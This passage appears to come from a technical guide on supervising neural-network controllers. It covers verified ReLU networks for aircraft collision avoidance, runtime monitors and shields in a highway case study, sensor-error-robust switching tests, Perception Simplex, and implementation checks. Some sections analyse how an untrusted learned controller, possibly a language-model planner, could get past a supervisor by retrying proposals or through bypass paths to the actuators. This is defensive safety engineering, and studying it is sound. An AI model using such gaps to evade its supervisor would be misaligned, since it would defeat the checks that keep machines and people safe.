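4. If the verifier reports a possible violation, Mosaic finds the surrounding region in which every neuron stays either on or off. Within that region the network is a single linear formula. Mosaic substitutes it into the original polynomials and has an exact solver decide whether the violation is real.

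The last step makes the method complete as well as sound, so for a ReLU network and bounded ranges, it reports a violation exactly when one exists. The exact solver remains tractable because its problem has one variable per network input, regardless of the number of neurons. The tiling matters just as much in practice because it reduces the number of queries. For the aircraft networks below, rewriting the query naively could produce up to 39 trillion queries, while Mosaic needed about 19,000.

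### What the aircraft networks got wrong

Teuber and colleagues ran their largest test on networks that help aircraft avoid collisions by climbing or descending. Each network has six hidden layers of 45 neurons and chooses one of nine advisories for the pilot. There is a separate network for each possible previous advisory. The researchers took the safe envelope from earlier work on the same problem and checked all cases in which the other aircraft flies level and is 6 to 40 seconds away.

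| Previous advisory | Result | Hours | Regions with violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| do not climb | safe | 0.35 | none |
| do not descend | safe | 0.28 | none |
| descend at 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5.45 | 49,428 |
| climb at 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5.18 | 34,658 |
| strengthen descent to 1,500 | unsafe | 4.05 | 5,360 |
| strengthen climb to 1,500 | unsafe | 4.89 | 11,323 |
| strengthen descent to 2,500 | unsafe | 3.66 | 5,259 |
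| strengthen climb to 2,500 | unsafe | 4.45 | 7,846 |

The long times are for listing every region. Finding the first violation took between 2 minutes and 1.4 hours. In one violation, the network tells the pilot to climb and then reverses the advice, and the two aircraft come dangerously close six seconds later. The proof for "do not climb" needed the exact solver because the linear approximation alone produced false alarms.

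The two "safe" results do not rule out all violations. The check ignores the advisory "clear of conflict", as the earlier proof did, and a partial search with the other aircraft climbing or descending found violations for both of these networks as well.

In a smaller experiment, perhaps more instructive for anyone who relies on testing, Teuber and colleagues trained a network to steer an airship in changing wind. The network performed very well on average, but the verifier showed that it was unsafe in large parts of the input space because it could not handle unlikely gusts.

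### The highway case study

For its 2025 conference, ABZ, which covers state-based formal methods, asked participants to keep a car safe on a simulated highway while a trained network drives. The proceedings, *Rigorous State-Based Methods* (Leuschel and Ishikawa, 2025), include five case study papers. The contents list at the bookseller Schweitzer Online shows solutions based on KeYmaera X, Asmeta, online model checking, a process algebra and a tool called STARK, but no title mentions Event-B or ProB.

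The KeYmaera X solution, *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* by Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, proves that the car never collides with another car in the same lane, however long the trip. Let *b* be the weakest braking the car can count on, *B*ₒ the hardest braking of the car ahead, and *L* the length of a car. The car is recoverable if it would stop behind the place where the other car stops:

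```
x + v²/(2b) + L  <  xₒ + vₒ²/(2Bₒ)
```

For a command *a* that leaves the car moving at the end of the period, the left side grows by (1 + *a*/*b*)(*vT* + *aT*²/2). This is the term from the wall example, with the chosen acceleration instead of the maximum. The same analysis applies to a car approaching from behind, in a frame of reference that moves at the speed limit, where speeding up to the limit looks like braking to a stop. The fallback brakes when the other car is ahead and accelerates when it is behind. The model contains only one other car, so the proof doesn't cover a car with others close ahead and behind, when the two fallbacks would conflict.

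ModelPlex turns this proof into one formula with three uses. A monitor tests the network's action and replaces it with the fallback if the test fails. A shield tests all the available actions and takes the permitted one that the network ranks highest, so the network has more influence over the action than it does with a monitor. A VerSAILLE query can also use the formula before the network is deployed.

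Prebet and colleagues did all three. They first had to train their own networks, because the ones supplied with the case study didn't match its written specification. In the specification, "brake" slows the car, but in the supplied networks it lowers a target speed by one step, so a car doing 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s accelerates to 15 m/s.

The query for their first network took 3.6 hours and returned nearly 15,000 regions with violations. A violation is only an action without a safety proof, so they ran the simulator from a sample state in each region to check for crashes. They found 538 crashes with the simulator's usual traffic, all avoidable by braking, and 3,593 when the car ahead made an emergency stop. They then ran 1,000 trips from recoverable states with the car ahead braking hard. The network crashed in 996 of them on its own and in none with the monitor or the shield.

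Cars in the usual traffic almost never brake hard, so training did not teach the network to respond to hard braking. For the second network, Prebet and colleagues gave other cars a 15 per cent chance of starting an emergency stop in each control cycle, and they cut the network to two layers of 16 neurons to make verification faster. This network drove 1,000 test trips behind a braking car without a crash, but the query still returned 11,059 regions, and simulating from those led to 4,852 crashes in the usual traffic and 8,713 with a braking car ahead.

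In 221 of those crashes, the car would have crashed even if it had braked fully, which contradicts the proof. The contradiction came from the simulator, which computes motion in discrete time steps. With finer steps, these unavoidable crashes disappeared, but the crashes caused by the network remained in almost all cases.

The Asmeta solution proves much less about the car. In *Safety enforcement for autonomous driving on a simulated highway using Asmeta models@run.time*, Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues put an enforcer between the supplied networks and the car. They wrote it as an abstract state machine, a set of guarded rules that update the state together, and calculated the required distance in much the same way as above. A model checker verified that the rules behave as intended, for example that the next action is SLOWER whenever the distance is too short. This is a property of the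 enforcer alone, and it doesn't imply that the car avoids a collision, or even that it brakes, given what Prebet and colleagues found about the supplied networks' "brake" action.

In tests, the enforcer nonetheless reduced crashes from 210 in 400 runs to one in 800 runs. In that one crash, the car could observe only the four nearest vehicles ahead across all lanes, so it noticed the one in its own lane too late. It also made decisions only once per second.

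A black-box enforcer can also interfere heavily with the network. This one replaced between 15 and 63 per cent of the network's actions, depending on the configuration. Under the most cautious rule, one of the cars covered only 80 m in 100 seconds, compared with 970 m without the enforcer. The rule made the car brake early, the car ahead drove out of sight, and the enforcer then switched off while the network slowed the car to a stop. Adding a rule that speeds the car up when the road is clear raised the distance to 1.44 km.

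Vu, Dunkelau and Leuschel had already applied ProB to the same simulator in 2024. According to Bombarda and colleagues, the ProB model gives the network a list of permitted operations to choose from, which makes it a shield. According to Prebet and colleagues, it doesn't model the car's continuous motion or support verifying the network. Of these solutions, only the KeYmaera X one uses a proof to connect the controller's rules to the physics.

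### Compute what the network will do next

A robot that meets unknown obstacles can't be fully verified beforehand, because the unsafe states aren't known until it detects the obstacles. Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Case Study*, moved the verification to run time. Their simulated Turtlebot, a small wheeled robot, has a network with two hidden layers of 64 ReLU neurons that takes position and heading as input and outputs speed and turning rate. The network learned to make a left turn from 100 demonstrations in a space without obstacles, and its inputs include no information about obstacles.

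Every 0.2 seconds, a tool called POLAR-Express computes a region that contains every position the robot could reach under this network over the next few steps. It replaces each neuron's function with a polynomial plus an error bound, passes these through the network layer by layer, and combines the result with the robot's equations of motion. If the region touches an obstacle, a conventional controller steers the robot around it. The network regains control once the region computed for it is clear of obstacles.

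The supervisor thus responds to what this network would do, while the switching condition M has to allow for any network. Retraining doesn't invalidate an earlier proof, since the tool analyses the current weights each time. But the designer has to choose how many steps to look ahead. Going from 10 steps to 30 raised the fallback's share of the driving time from 27 to 32 per cent, because errors accumulate and enlarge the region. More accurate polynomials take longer to compute, and only those up to degree 3 could be computed within the 0.2 seconds.

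That limit refers to average run times, so some checks may finish late. A safety case would need a worst-case run time and a rule for handling checks that miss their deadline. Yang and colleagues also assume that the conventional controller is safe and returns the robot to a state the network can handle. They test only whether the region avoids obstacles, not whether it ends inside a recoverable set, though this omission matters less for a robot modelled as changing speed instantly.

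### How large a network can be

The aircraft networks have 270 ReLU neurons each. According to Teuber and colleagues, earlier work with guarantees over unlimited time in similar settings used networks of at most 30 neurons. A literature search in October 2026 found no larger network with such a guarantee, so the 270 neurons reached in 2024 still appear to be the maximum. The two highway networks from 2025 didn't raise that maximum, and neither passed verification.

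Some papers report verifying much larger networks, with up to hundreds of thousands of neurons, but usually only for local robustness, meaning that small changes to one given input don't change the output. A controller needs a property that holds for all inputs, and in the worst case the time needed to prove it doubles with each added neuron. Other tools analyse the network and the machine together over a fixed period. According to Mitsch's *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning*, growing approximation errors limit these tools' guarantees to a few seconds in practice, which tells us little about a flight of several hours.

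Another obstacle is the lack of networks that are safe over unlimited time, which Teuber and colleagues call the current bottleneck for further case studies. The highway results support this view, and verification has so far been better at finding faults in networks than at proving them safe.

For choosing between the two treatments, the following rule seems reasonable.

1. Start with the black box if a verified fallback exists. Its proof survives retraining and doesn't depend on the network's size.
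2. Measure how often the supervisor intervenes, including in situations that training rarely produced. If the rate is acceptable, stop there.
3. If it isn't, test commands instead of states, or use a shield. Both need only the envelope proof.
4. If interventions are still too frequent, run the query on the network. This is realistic for up to a few hundred ReLU neurons, a handful of inputs and an envelope expressed in polynomials. Use the regions with violations to improve training, and keep the monitor until the query has no solutions.
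5. If there is no fallback, or the outputs themselves need a guarantee, plan for network verification from the start and choose a network small enough for it. Every retrained version needs a new query, so this suits a network that rarely changes.

Under the theorem, a designer could in principle remove the monitor after a successful query. But the theorem applies only to the machine as modelled, and a monitor can also check at run time whether the real machine still behaves like the model.

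## Allow for a supervisor that sees the state imperfectly

The switching condition M and the proof about the wall use the vehicle's true position and speed. A real supervisor has only estimates of these, and on a machine with cameras the estimates often come from another neural network. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026) addresses the case where the controller works from an estimate but the safety condition must hold for the true state.

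The difference can cause a crash even when everything else in the proof is right. Suppose the vehicle appears to be 20.5 m from the wall and moving at 10 m/s. M requires 20.375 m, so the check passes. The vehicle is actually 19.5 m away and moving at 10.5 m/s. After half a second of full acceleration, it is 14 m away, moving at 11.5 m/s, and needs 16.5 m to stop. The fallback then brakes fully, but the vehicle still hits the wall at 4.5 m/s.

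### Add a bounded error to the test

Let *xm* and *vm* be the measured position and speed, and suppose the errors never exceed *ex* and *ev*. The supervisor then applies M to the worst state that the measurements allow:

```
Mr:   (xm + ex) + (vm + ev)T + AT²/2 + (vm + ev + AT)²/(2B)  ≤  W
```

The left side of M grows with both position and speed, so if Mr holds for the measurements, M holds for the true state. If Mr fails, the fallback brakes, and that half of the proof uses no measurements at all. R therefore holds for the true state at every moment, as before. (A fallback that steers by its sensors would need a proof that allows for their errors too.)

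With errors of up to 1 m in distance and 0.5 m/s in speed, the required distance at a measured 10 m/s grows from 20.4 m to 23.0 m. The speed error accounts for 1.7 m of the increase, and at 30 m/s it would account for 4.2 m.

In the Event-B model, replacing M with Mr in the guard of `Drive` is a valid refinement because Mr implies M. The matching change to `Brake`, from ¬M to ¬Mr, fails because guard strengthening requires ¬Mr to imply ¬M, and there are states where M holds but the supervisor can't confirm it. Deleting ¬M from the guard of the abstract `Brake` fixes this. The proof that braking preserves R still holds, since it never used ¬M.

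Control engineers often use a barrier function instead, a function *h* of the state that is at least zero exactly in the safe states. For the wall, *h* could be *W* − *x* − *v*²/(2*B*). A command is acceptable if it keeps *h* from falling faster than a limit, which shrinks to zero as *h* does. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020) proposed a version that tolerates measurement errors if they have a known bound and the measurements determine the state uniquely. Cosner, Singletary and colleagues tested the idea on a Segway with a stereo camera in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2021). The method in *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) needs only the error bound. It determines whether the machine stays in the original safe set and, if not, the size of the larger set it stays in.

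### Separate the true state from the perceived state

The wall example needs only one formula, and it is easy to see how each error affects it. For controllers with several events, *Robustifying Controller Specifications of Cyber-Physical Systems Against Perceptual Uncertainty* (Kobayashi, Salay and colleagues, 2021) automates the repair in a plug-in for Rodin. The modeller first proves a model safe without sensor error and specifies which true states are possible for each perceived state. The plug-in then duplicates the state. The controller's guards test the perceived copy, while its actions and the safety invariant refer to the true one. This usually breaks the safety proof, so the plug-in then changes the controller's events.

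The example is a pool that must stay between 30 and 40 °C. One event heats the water when it is below 30, another changes the temperature within the range, and a third cools the water when it is above 40. With a sensor error of up to 3 degrees, the controller may read 29 when the water is at 32, add 11 degrees, and heat the pool to 43.

At a reading of 29 the true temperature is between 26 and 32, so the controller can't tell whether the first or the second event applies. The plug-in offers two repairs:

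- Action-preserving robustification allows only the changes that both events would allow, here an increase of 4 to 8 degrees.
- Action-repurposing robustification uses the action of one event, restricted to amounts that are safe from every possible true temperature.

The two repairs give different results if, to save energy, the second event may change the temperature by at most 4 degrees. Let *e* be the largest sensor error. When the highest possible true temperature is exactly 30, the lowest is 30 − 2*e*, which needs 2*e* degrees of heating. The first repair respects the 4-degree limit, so it works for errors up to 2 degrees. The second ignores the limit and needs only that the possible temperatures, which span 2*e* degrees, fit inside the ten-degree range, so it works for errors up to 5 degrees. For larger errors, the designer has to use a better sensor or relax the invariant.

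Applying either repair by hand to `Drive` and `Brake` makes the vehicle brake whenever M might fail, which is the same test as Mr. Kobayashi and colleagues also note that a repaired controller need not refine the original in Event-B's sense, because its guards need not be stronger. The same obstacle arose with `Brake`.

The method assumes that the controller perceives the state afresh after each action, so errors don't accumulate. A robot that estimates its position by counting wheel turns breaks this assumption. A controller with *n* events can also grow to 2ⁿ − 1 events, although the plug-in removes those that can never occur. The later pull-over models by Kobayashi and colleagues don't use the method, so how well it would work for a vehicle and real numbers is unknown.

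### Why a camera network has no such bound

All these repairs need an error bound that always holds. Manufacturers can supply one for many sensors. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) cites a bound of 2 cm for one LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser beams. Such a bound is usually unavailable for a network that finds obstacles in camera images.

The worst perception errors are large. If the network misses a truck, for example, the supervisor has no distance estimate to correct. Bansal and colleagues list four fatal crashes with public investigation reports. In three, the driving system failed to detect a truck, a semi-trailer or a crash barrier in its path. In the fourth, the system kept changing its classification of a pedestrian and eventually ignored the person. Bansal and colleagues caution that these lapses didn't necessarily cause the crashes.

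Testing can't supply the bound either, since the error on the next image could exceed the largest error on a million tested images. Verification would need a formula that defines which images contain a truck, and nobody has one. Finally, an image may not determine the state. A white trailer against a bright sky can look almost like an empty road, a situation the 2020 uniqueness assumption excludes.

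A designer can often get a statistical bound on the error, for example that it stays below a metre in 99.9 per cent of cases. Using that metre in Mr leaves the other 0.1 per cent of cases unaccounted for.

### Certify the whole set of commands

*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, a draft preprint by Wan, Xie and colleagues (September 2026), shows what can go wrong when the supervisor sees the state imperfectly. It covers any untrusted source of proposals, including a planner based on a language model, and calls a proposal viable if executing it keeps the machine safe and leaves the fallback able to take over.

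Suppose the supervisor tests each proposal statistically and wrongly admits 5 per cent of the unsafe ones. If the learned controller proposes another command after each rejection, it gets many chances to benefit from a mistake. When all its proposals are unsafe and the mistakes are independent, the probability that the supervisor admits at least one is

```
1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40   after ten tries
1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 0.92   after fifty
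```

Retrying is enough to cause this, even without bad intent. Mistakes that never coincide are worse than independent ones, because the probability then reaches 0.5 after ten tries and 1 after twenty. Retrying makes no difference if the mistakes always coincide. The shield from the highway study, which gives the network a choice of actions, would have the same problem if its test were statistical.

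The first theorem identifies what to control instead. Let *S* be the set of commands the supervisor would admit at this moment, and let *V(x)* be the set of viable commands in the true state *x*. Given what the supervisor has observed,

```
worst case of P(the machine executes a non-viable proposal)  =  P(S ⊄ V(x))
```

where the worst case ranges over all learned controllers. The probability on the right is the chance that the admitted set contains even one bad command. The proof is short. If the machine executes a non-viable proposal, that proposal was in *S*, so *S* contained a bad command. Conversely, whenever *S* contains a bad command, some controller would pick it.

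That controller may need access to the true state, which a real network doesn't have. A particular network may therefore do less harm than the theorem allows, but a guarantee based on its behavior would have to be redone after retraining.

The second half of the theorem covers a whole run. If αₜ bounds the probability of a bad set at check *t*, then

```
P(safety violation)  ≤  α₁ + α₂ + … + αₙ + η
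```

for every learned controller, even if somebody replaces it in the middle of the run. Here η is the probability that the safety case made at design time is wrong. The sum grows quickly. At two checks a second there are 7,200 in an hour, so keeping the total below one in a million leaves about one in 7 billion for each check.

Both halves depend on the no-bypass assumption that the machine executes a proposed command only if it is in *S*, engages the fallback otherwise, and gives the learned controller no other way to reach the actuators. The software and hardware must enforce this. The controller must also be unable to influence the test for membership in *S* except through the command it proposes. A supervisor that tests only the proposed commands meets this requirement, but one that skips the test when the network reports high confidence has a bypass.

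The theorem proves how the risks combine, but it takes the viable set, the fallback's correctness and the value of η as given, so it assumes most of what the earlier sections worked to establish. The sound-set condition is necessary only for admitting commands soundly, since a command without a proof of viability may still be harmless.

### Admit what is safe in every possible state

To get a sound set from uncertain measurements, Wan and colleagues let the supervisor keep a set *C* of all the states it can't exclude, and admit only commands that are viable in every one of them. If the supervisor computes this without random sampling, then

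```
P(safety violation)  ≤  Γ + η
```

where Γ is the probability that the true state ever leaves *C* during the run. Retrying no longer matters, because all the statistical risk is now in the estimate of the state. The test Mr is an example, in which *C* is a rectangle of positions and speeds and Γ is zero if the error bounds are certain. The repurposed heater follows the same rule.

It is easy to mistake a statistical bound on each quantity for a bound on all of them together. If position and speed each lie within their limits 95 per cent of the time, independently, both do so only 90 per cent of the time. With 13 such quantities, the figure is 51 per cent. A less obvious mistake is to assume that a bound measured with one learned controller applies to others. Γ has to hold for every learned controller, but engineers usually measure a camera's errors while one particular network drives.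 A retrained network takes the vehicle to other places and shows the camera other views, so the measured error rate may no longer apply, and the safety case would then need to be revisited.

### When two states look alike

The second theorem limits what any supervisor can achieve. Take two situations, an empty road and a road blocked by the white trailer. Accelerating is viable in the first and not in the second. Define three numbers:

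- α is the probability that the supervisor admits a non-viable command in front of the trailer.
- β is the probability that it refuses acceleration on the empty road.
- δ measures how well the supervisor's observations distinguish the two, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). Formally it is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two situations give to any one event.

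Then

```
α + β + δ  ≥  1
```

On the empty road, the supervisor admits acceleration with probability at least 1 − β. In front of the trailer, that probability can be at most δ lower, so it is at least 1 − β − δ. Admitting acceleration there is an error, so α is also at least 1 − β − δ.

If the images are indistinguishable and the supervisor allows acceleration on 99 per cent of empty roads, it also allows acceleration towards at least 99 per cent of such trailers. Even if δ is 0.9, the error rate is at least 9 per cent. More images from the same camera help only if they differ between the two situations.

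Safe operation is still possible. The designer may be able to show that the second situation can't arise, as on a closed track. Otherwise the supervisor can restrict itself to commands that are safe in both situations, or hand over to the fallback. A better sensor raises δ.

### Perception Simplex: check the camera with a simpler detector

A camera can miss a trailer that blends into the sky, but the trailer still reflects a laser beam. Bansal and colleagues therefore keep the neural network for driving and add a LiDAR detector simple enough to analyse. The detector reports an object's presence and distance but doesn't classify it. Overestimating the distance is dangerous, so that error needs a strict bound, while underestimating it only reduces performance.

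The detector uses an existing algorithm called Depth Clustering. A rotating LiDAR has a stack of lasers at fixed angles, so it measures points in columns. The algorithm goes up each column and computes the slope from one point to the next. It marks the boundary between road and obstacle where the slope changes by more than 10 degrees.

On flat ground, with an upright obstacle and exact measurements, the algorithm detects every obstacle that two neighbouring beams hit. The slope goes from 0 degrees on the road to some angle at the first point on the obstacle, then to 90 degrees between the two points on it, so one of these two changes must be at least 45 degrees. The beams spread out with distance, so the smallest obstacle that the algorithm is sure to detect gets larger. Bansal and colleagues bound its height by a linear function of distance and extend the analysis to slopes, raised obstacles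 and sensor noise.

While driving, the supervisor compares the two lists of obstacles. If the LiDAR detector finds something that the network missed and the vehicle could hit it within its stopping time, the vehicle brakes. This works if the vehicle can stop within the distance *D* at which detection is certain. With braking *a* and delay *L*, the speed limit is

```
v  ≤  √( (aL)² + 2aD ) − aL
```

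In their simulation, *a* is 7.5 m/s², *L* is 0.01 s, and the obstacle is the back of a car, 0.75 m high. The limit is 17.71 m/s (64 km/h), which corresponds to a *D* of only about 21 m, although the sensor's range is 100 m.

The chosen delay is too short for a guarantee. The paper's measurements give a worst case of 38 ms for detection and 10 ms for fault handling, not counting the wait for the next LiDAR frame. The simulation also allows a distance error of only 0.1 m, whereas the test on road data tolerated 0.1 m plus 5 per cent of the distance, or 1.16 m at this range. Reworking the formula gives lower limits.

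| Allowances, each added to those above | Speed limit |
|---|---|
| as in the simulation | 17.7 m/s |
| worst measured computing time, 48 ms | 17.4 m/s |
| waiting up to 0.1 s for a frame (an assumed figure) | 16.7 m/s |
| distance error of 1.16 m instead of 0.1 m | 16.3 m/s |

The road test used 16 clear-weather scenes from Waymo's public data, in which 7,565 labelled obstacles posed a risk of collision. In an automatic comparison, the detector met the requirements for 7,402 of them. Bansal and colleagues inspected the other 163 by hand. They attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and 10 to a single vehicle that the algorithm had split in two, which left no missed obstacles. The result is encouraging, but it depends on the researchers' own judgement of those 163 cases.

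They also ran 2,400 simulations with another vehicle in the way, in three configurations. In one, they suppressed the network's obstacle reports. In another, the approaching vehicle braked from the start, which is the best any supervisor could do. At starting speeds below 17.71 m/s, these two configurations had the same outcomes, including collisions where the obstacle was too close for anyone to stop. At higher speeds, the supervised vehicle collided more often than the one that braked from the start.

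The guarantee covers obstacles that are stationary or moving away, in weather that lets the LiDAR's beams through. By the paper's rule of thumb, haze cuts the LiDAR's range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth, which would lower the speed limit to about 12 m/s in haze and 3.6 m/s in dense fog. The proof covers the step that separates obstacles from the road, but not the later steps that group points and filter out noise. The supervisor also doesn't intervene if the network detects an obstacle and drives into it anyway, so a complete design still needs a switching condition like Mr that uses distances from the verified detector.

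### Synergistic Simplex: let the checker use the network

A detector without lane information makes the vehicle brake for cars parked beside its path. *Synergistic Simplex*, from May 2026, reduces this unnecessary braking by letting the safety layer use the network's lane detection. If the network fails to report an obstacle, the safety layer brakes if the obstacle is in the vehicle's own lane, releases the throttle if it is in the next lane, and ignores it if it is further away. The safety layer can also send the network the obstacles it missed and request a new plan before overriding the old one.

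Using a network's output inside the safety layer normally defeats the layer's purpose. The paper permits it only for functions independent of the supervised one, meaning that neither depends on the other's output. Lane detection qualifies, but a preprocessing step that feeds the obstacle network doesn't, because a single fault there could cause both the network and its checker to fail.

By the theorem, a failure of obstacle detection alone never leads to unsafe behaviour if lane detection is correct. The proof also assumes working sensors, static obstacles and a safety layer that is correct within its domain. The paper argues that a vehicle with wrong lane information is unsafe anyway, just as one with broken brakes would be. But if the network misses an obstacle ahead and also places it in the wrong lane, Perception Simplex would brake, whereas Synergistic Simplex might only release the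 throttle. Under the paper's formulas, if each fault has a 50 per cent chance of propagating along each link (an invented figure), the probability of unsafe behaviour when both functions fail is 50 per cent with Perception Simplex, 62.5 per cent with Synergistic Simplex and 75 per cent with neither.

How often both functions fail together therefore matters, but the definition of independence doesn't address it. Two functions count as independent even if they share an input or an earlier processing step. In the experiments, one end-to-end driving network produced both the lane and obstacle outputs, so glare or an unfamiliar street could affect both.

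Each design was run ten times per scenario in the CARLA driving simulator. The roads had no traffic, and the network's response to the obstacle was suppressed.

| Design | Obstacle in own lane: collisions | Obstacle beside the lane: runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| network alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | none | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex, lane information only | none | 7 of 10 |

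No design hit the obstacle beside the lane. Runs that finished under either safety layer took about 15 seconds, compared with 10.5 for the network alone. When the obstacle was in the lane, both designs with a safety layer stopped and stayed there. In a separate simulator, nuPlan, a planner that could accept the safety layer's constraints found a way past in 29 of 39 runs.

The driving network in CARLA couldn't accept such constraints, so no experiment combined the two directions of communication. The experiments show that lane information makes the safety layer much less obstructive. However, they assumed correct lane detection throughout, so they don't test the case in which incorrect lane information makes the vehicle less safe.

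## Check that the running system matches the proved model

A proof covers a model, but the machine runs code on real hardware. A reviewer can check in six steps that the running system matches the model, starting with desk work and moving on to tests.

1. List every axiom, every guard on an untrusted event and every timing constant, and find the evidence for each.
2. Trace every path from the learned controller to the actuators.
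3. Look for single faults that would disable the learned controller together with the supervisor or the fallback.
4. Measure the longest switching delay and compare it with the value in the proof.
5. Turn the invariants into checks in the code, and inject failures during mode changes.
6. Record which changes would invalidate which proofs.

Nesti and colleagues built two machines that make good examples, the pendulum and a small rover that drives along a corridor. They tested both machines without formally verifying either, but they published the configuration and measurements a reviewer needs.

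### List the assumptions

The list for the vehicle and satellite models of the earlier sections would include these entries.

| Assumption | Where it enters the proof | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| the brakes deliver at least *B* | axiom | tests on the worst permitted surface, with worn brakes and full load |
| the vehicle accelerates at no more than *A* | guard on the learned controller's event | the motor's torque limit, tested downhill |
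| the brakes respond within *T* | constant in the switching condition | delay measured from sensor to actuator |
| measurement errors stay within *ex* and *ev* | constants in the test Mr | the manufacturer's bound and the conditions under which it holds |
| the supervisor runs in every cycle | the `observed` flag | the scheduler's settings, and a watchdog |
| the software reports every relevant fault in the cycle it occurs | the link from the Unit Manager to the hardware | fault-detection tests for each unit |

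The last two entries come from the way the model orders its events. They are not axioms or constants, so a search of the contexts would miss them.

The rover shows how easily an assumption can go unenforced. Its network takes three distances from a LiDAR and outputs a speed and a turning rate. The supervisor defines three zones around the rover. An obstacle in the outer zone limits the speed to 1.5 m/s, one in the middle zone limits it to 1 m/s, and one in the inner zone stops the rover until a person acknowledges the stop. Nesti and colleagues tested the front zones at close to the rover's top speed of 3 m/s. They made the side zones smaller to avoid constant false stops in a corridor two metres wide, and justified this by saying that the network never requests more than 1 m/s.

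That limit comes from the network's last layer, which is untrusted software. In a later experiment, Nesti and colleagues simulated an attack that doubled the network's output. The rover could then reach the side zones at twice the speed for which they had been judged sufficient. The supervisor reduced the rover's speed near the walls, and it still finished the course without a safety stop, but one successful run is weak evidence that the zones are sufficient at the higher speed. A limiter on the trusted side would make the original speed assumption hold again.

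Some assumptions fail long after the review. Hobbs and colleagues point out that real systems generally deviate from their models, and a large enough deviation invalidates the guarantee. Checking assumptions during operation is therefore worthwhile wherever the machine can measure them. For example, the vehicle can record its deceleration each time the fallback brakes fully. A value below *B* means the proof no longer applies to that vehicle, even if it stopped in time.

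### Trace every path to the actuators

On the rover, a hypervisor (a small program that divides one computer into isolated virtual machines) gives each side its own processor cores, memory and ports. The trusted side has the Ethernet port for the LiDAR and the USB port for the motors. The neural network's side has the camera and the internet connection. The two sides communicate through two memory buffers, and each side can write to one buffer but only read the other.

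A reviewer should compare this design with the hypervisor's configuration file, line by line. Devices with direct memory access need particular attention because they can write to memory without going through the processor. Debugging connectors, remote maintenance and software updates can also give the network's side a path to the motors that is missing from the architecture diagram.

The network can also delay the supervisor without sending a command, by saturating the memory bus. The hypervisor reduces this risk by dividing the cache between them and reserving memory bandwidth for each. Engineers can test this protection by replacing the network with a program that writes to every address it can reach and uses as much memory bandwidth as it can, then measuring whether the supervisor still meets its deadlines.

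Even the permitted path needs protection, since the supervisor reads data that the network wrote. A malformed message must not crash the supervisor or leave it waiting. The trusted side should copy each message once, check the copy's length, age and values, and use only that copy, so that the network can't change a command after the check.

### Look for faults that both sides share

Isolation stops a fault from spreading, but it doesn't protect against one that affects both sides at once. The two machines differ considerably in how much their sides share.

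| | Pendulum | Rover |
|---|---|---|
| Chip and hypervisor | shared | shared |
| Operating system | Linux for the network, a small real-time system for the fallback | Ubuntu Linux 22.04 on both sides |
| Communication software | different on each side | the same release of ROS 2, a robotics toolkit, on both sides |
| Sensors | both sides use the same two angle sensors | both sides use the LiDAR, and only the network's side uses the camera |

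Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, cite experience with digital controls in nuclear plants, where the main concern is that identical copies share software faults, and the established defence is to use diverse designs. By that standard, the pendulum is better protected than the rover. Nesti and colleagues made the rover's trusted copy of Linux harder to attack by removing internet access and unneeded services, but a bug in the Linux kernel or in ROS 2 could still stop both copies. They also report that ROS 2 sometimes behaved unexpectedly.

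A fault in a sensor shared by the network and the supervisor can be hard to notice. If the pendulum's angle sensor freezes at a value near upright, the network issues the wrong commands, but the supervisor's check uses the same frozen value and keeps passing, so the system never switches to the fallback. A second sensor would reveal the fault, and so would a check that the reading changes as expected from the motor commands.

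Both sides of each machine share the chip, the hypervisor and the power supply, so the reviewer should ask what the actuators do when the whole computer stops. A rover is safe if its motor controller brakes when commands stop arriving. A drone or a pendulum has no such passive safe state, so its fallback may need a separate computer.

### Measure the switching delay

For the pendulum, *T* must be longer than the supervisor's period of 2 milliseconds, because it has to last until the actuators respond, and the task that reads the sensors and commands the motor runs only every 4 milliseconds. When both tasks are due, the supervisor runs first. If it uses the control task's readings, the worst case is as follows.

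| Time (ms) | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The control task reads a safe state. Immediately afterwards, the pendulum leaves the recoverable region. |
| 4 | The supervisor runs with the old reading. The control task then reads the new state and sends another command from the network. |
| 6 | The supervisor processes the new reading and selects the fallback. |
| 8 | The control task sends the fallback's first command. |

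A proof of timely switching for this pendulum would therefore have to cover 8 milliseconds of arbitrary commands, four times the supervisor's period. Faster code would hardly shorten the delay, because almost all of it is spent waiting for the next task to start. The longest measured times for reading the sensors, exchanging data with the network, computing the recoverability number and choosing a controller add up to less than 13 microseconds.

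The largest of many measurements is also not an upper bound. The slowest of the network's 10,000 round trips came close to the deadline, and at one per cycle those samples cover only 40 seconds of operation. A slower round trip would only engage the fallback, but the fallback does not protect against a late supervisor. The supervisor's worst-case time has to come from an analysis of the code's longest path or, failing that, from measurements under the hostile load described above plus a generous margin.

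A single test of the rover's reaction time can mislead. When Nesti and colleagues threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the supervisor ordered a stop within 100 milliseconds. But the LiDAR, the supervisor and the motor software each run once every 100 milliseconds. If they aren't synchronised and an obstacle appears at the worst moment, the motor software might not respond for nearly 300 milliseconds, in which time a rover moving at 3 m/s travels about 0.9 m. The tester has to vary when the obstacle appears, or calculate the worst alignment as in the table.

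### Put the invariants into the code

A programmer can copy most mode invariants directly into the supervisor's code. For the satellite with a learned mode, two of the checks would be:

```
at the end of every control cycle:
    check  u_next ∈ Serve(next)
    check  source ≠ NETWORK  or  u_next = NAV_LEARNED
```

The checks belong at the end of the cycle. An Event-B invariant holds between events, but code changes the variables one at a time, so correct code may temporarily violate the invariant partway through an update.

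The value of `source` should come from the hardware that selects the reaction wheel's commands. If it comes from the supervisor's own record, the check compares the record with itself and misses any mismatch with the hardware. In many languages, a failed standard `assert` stops the program, which here would be the supervisor. Flight code should instead log the failure and engage the fallback without relying on the mode record, which may be wrong.

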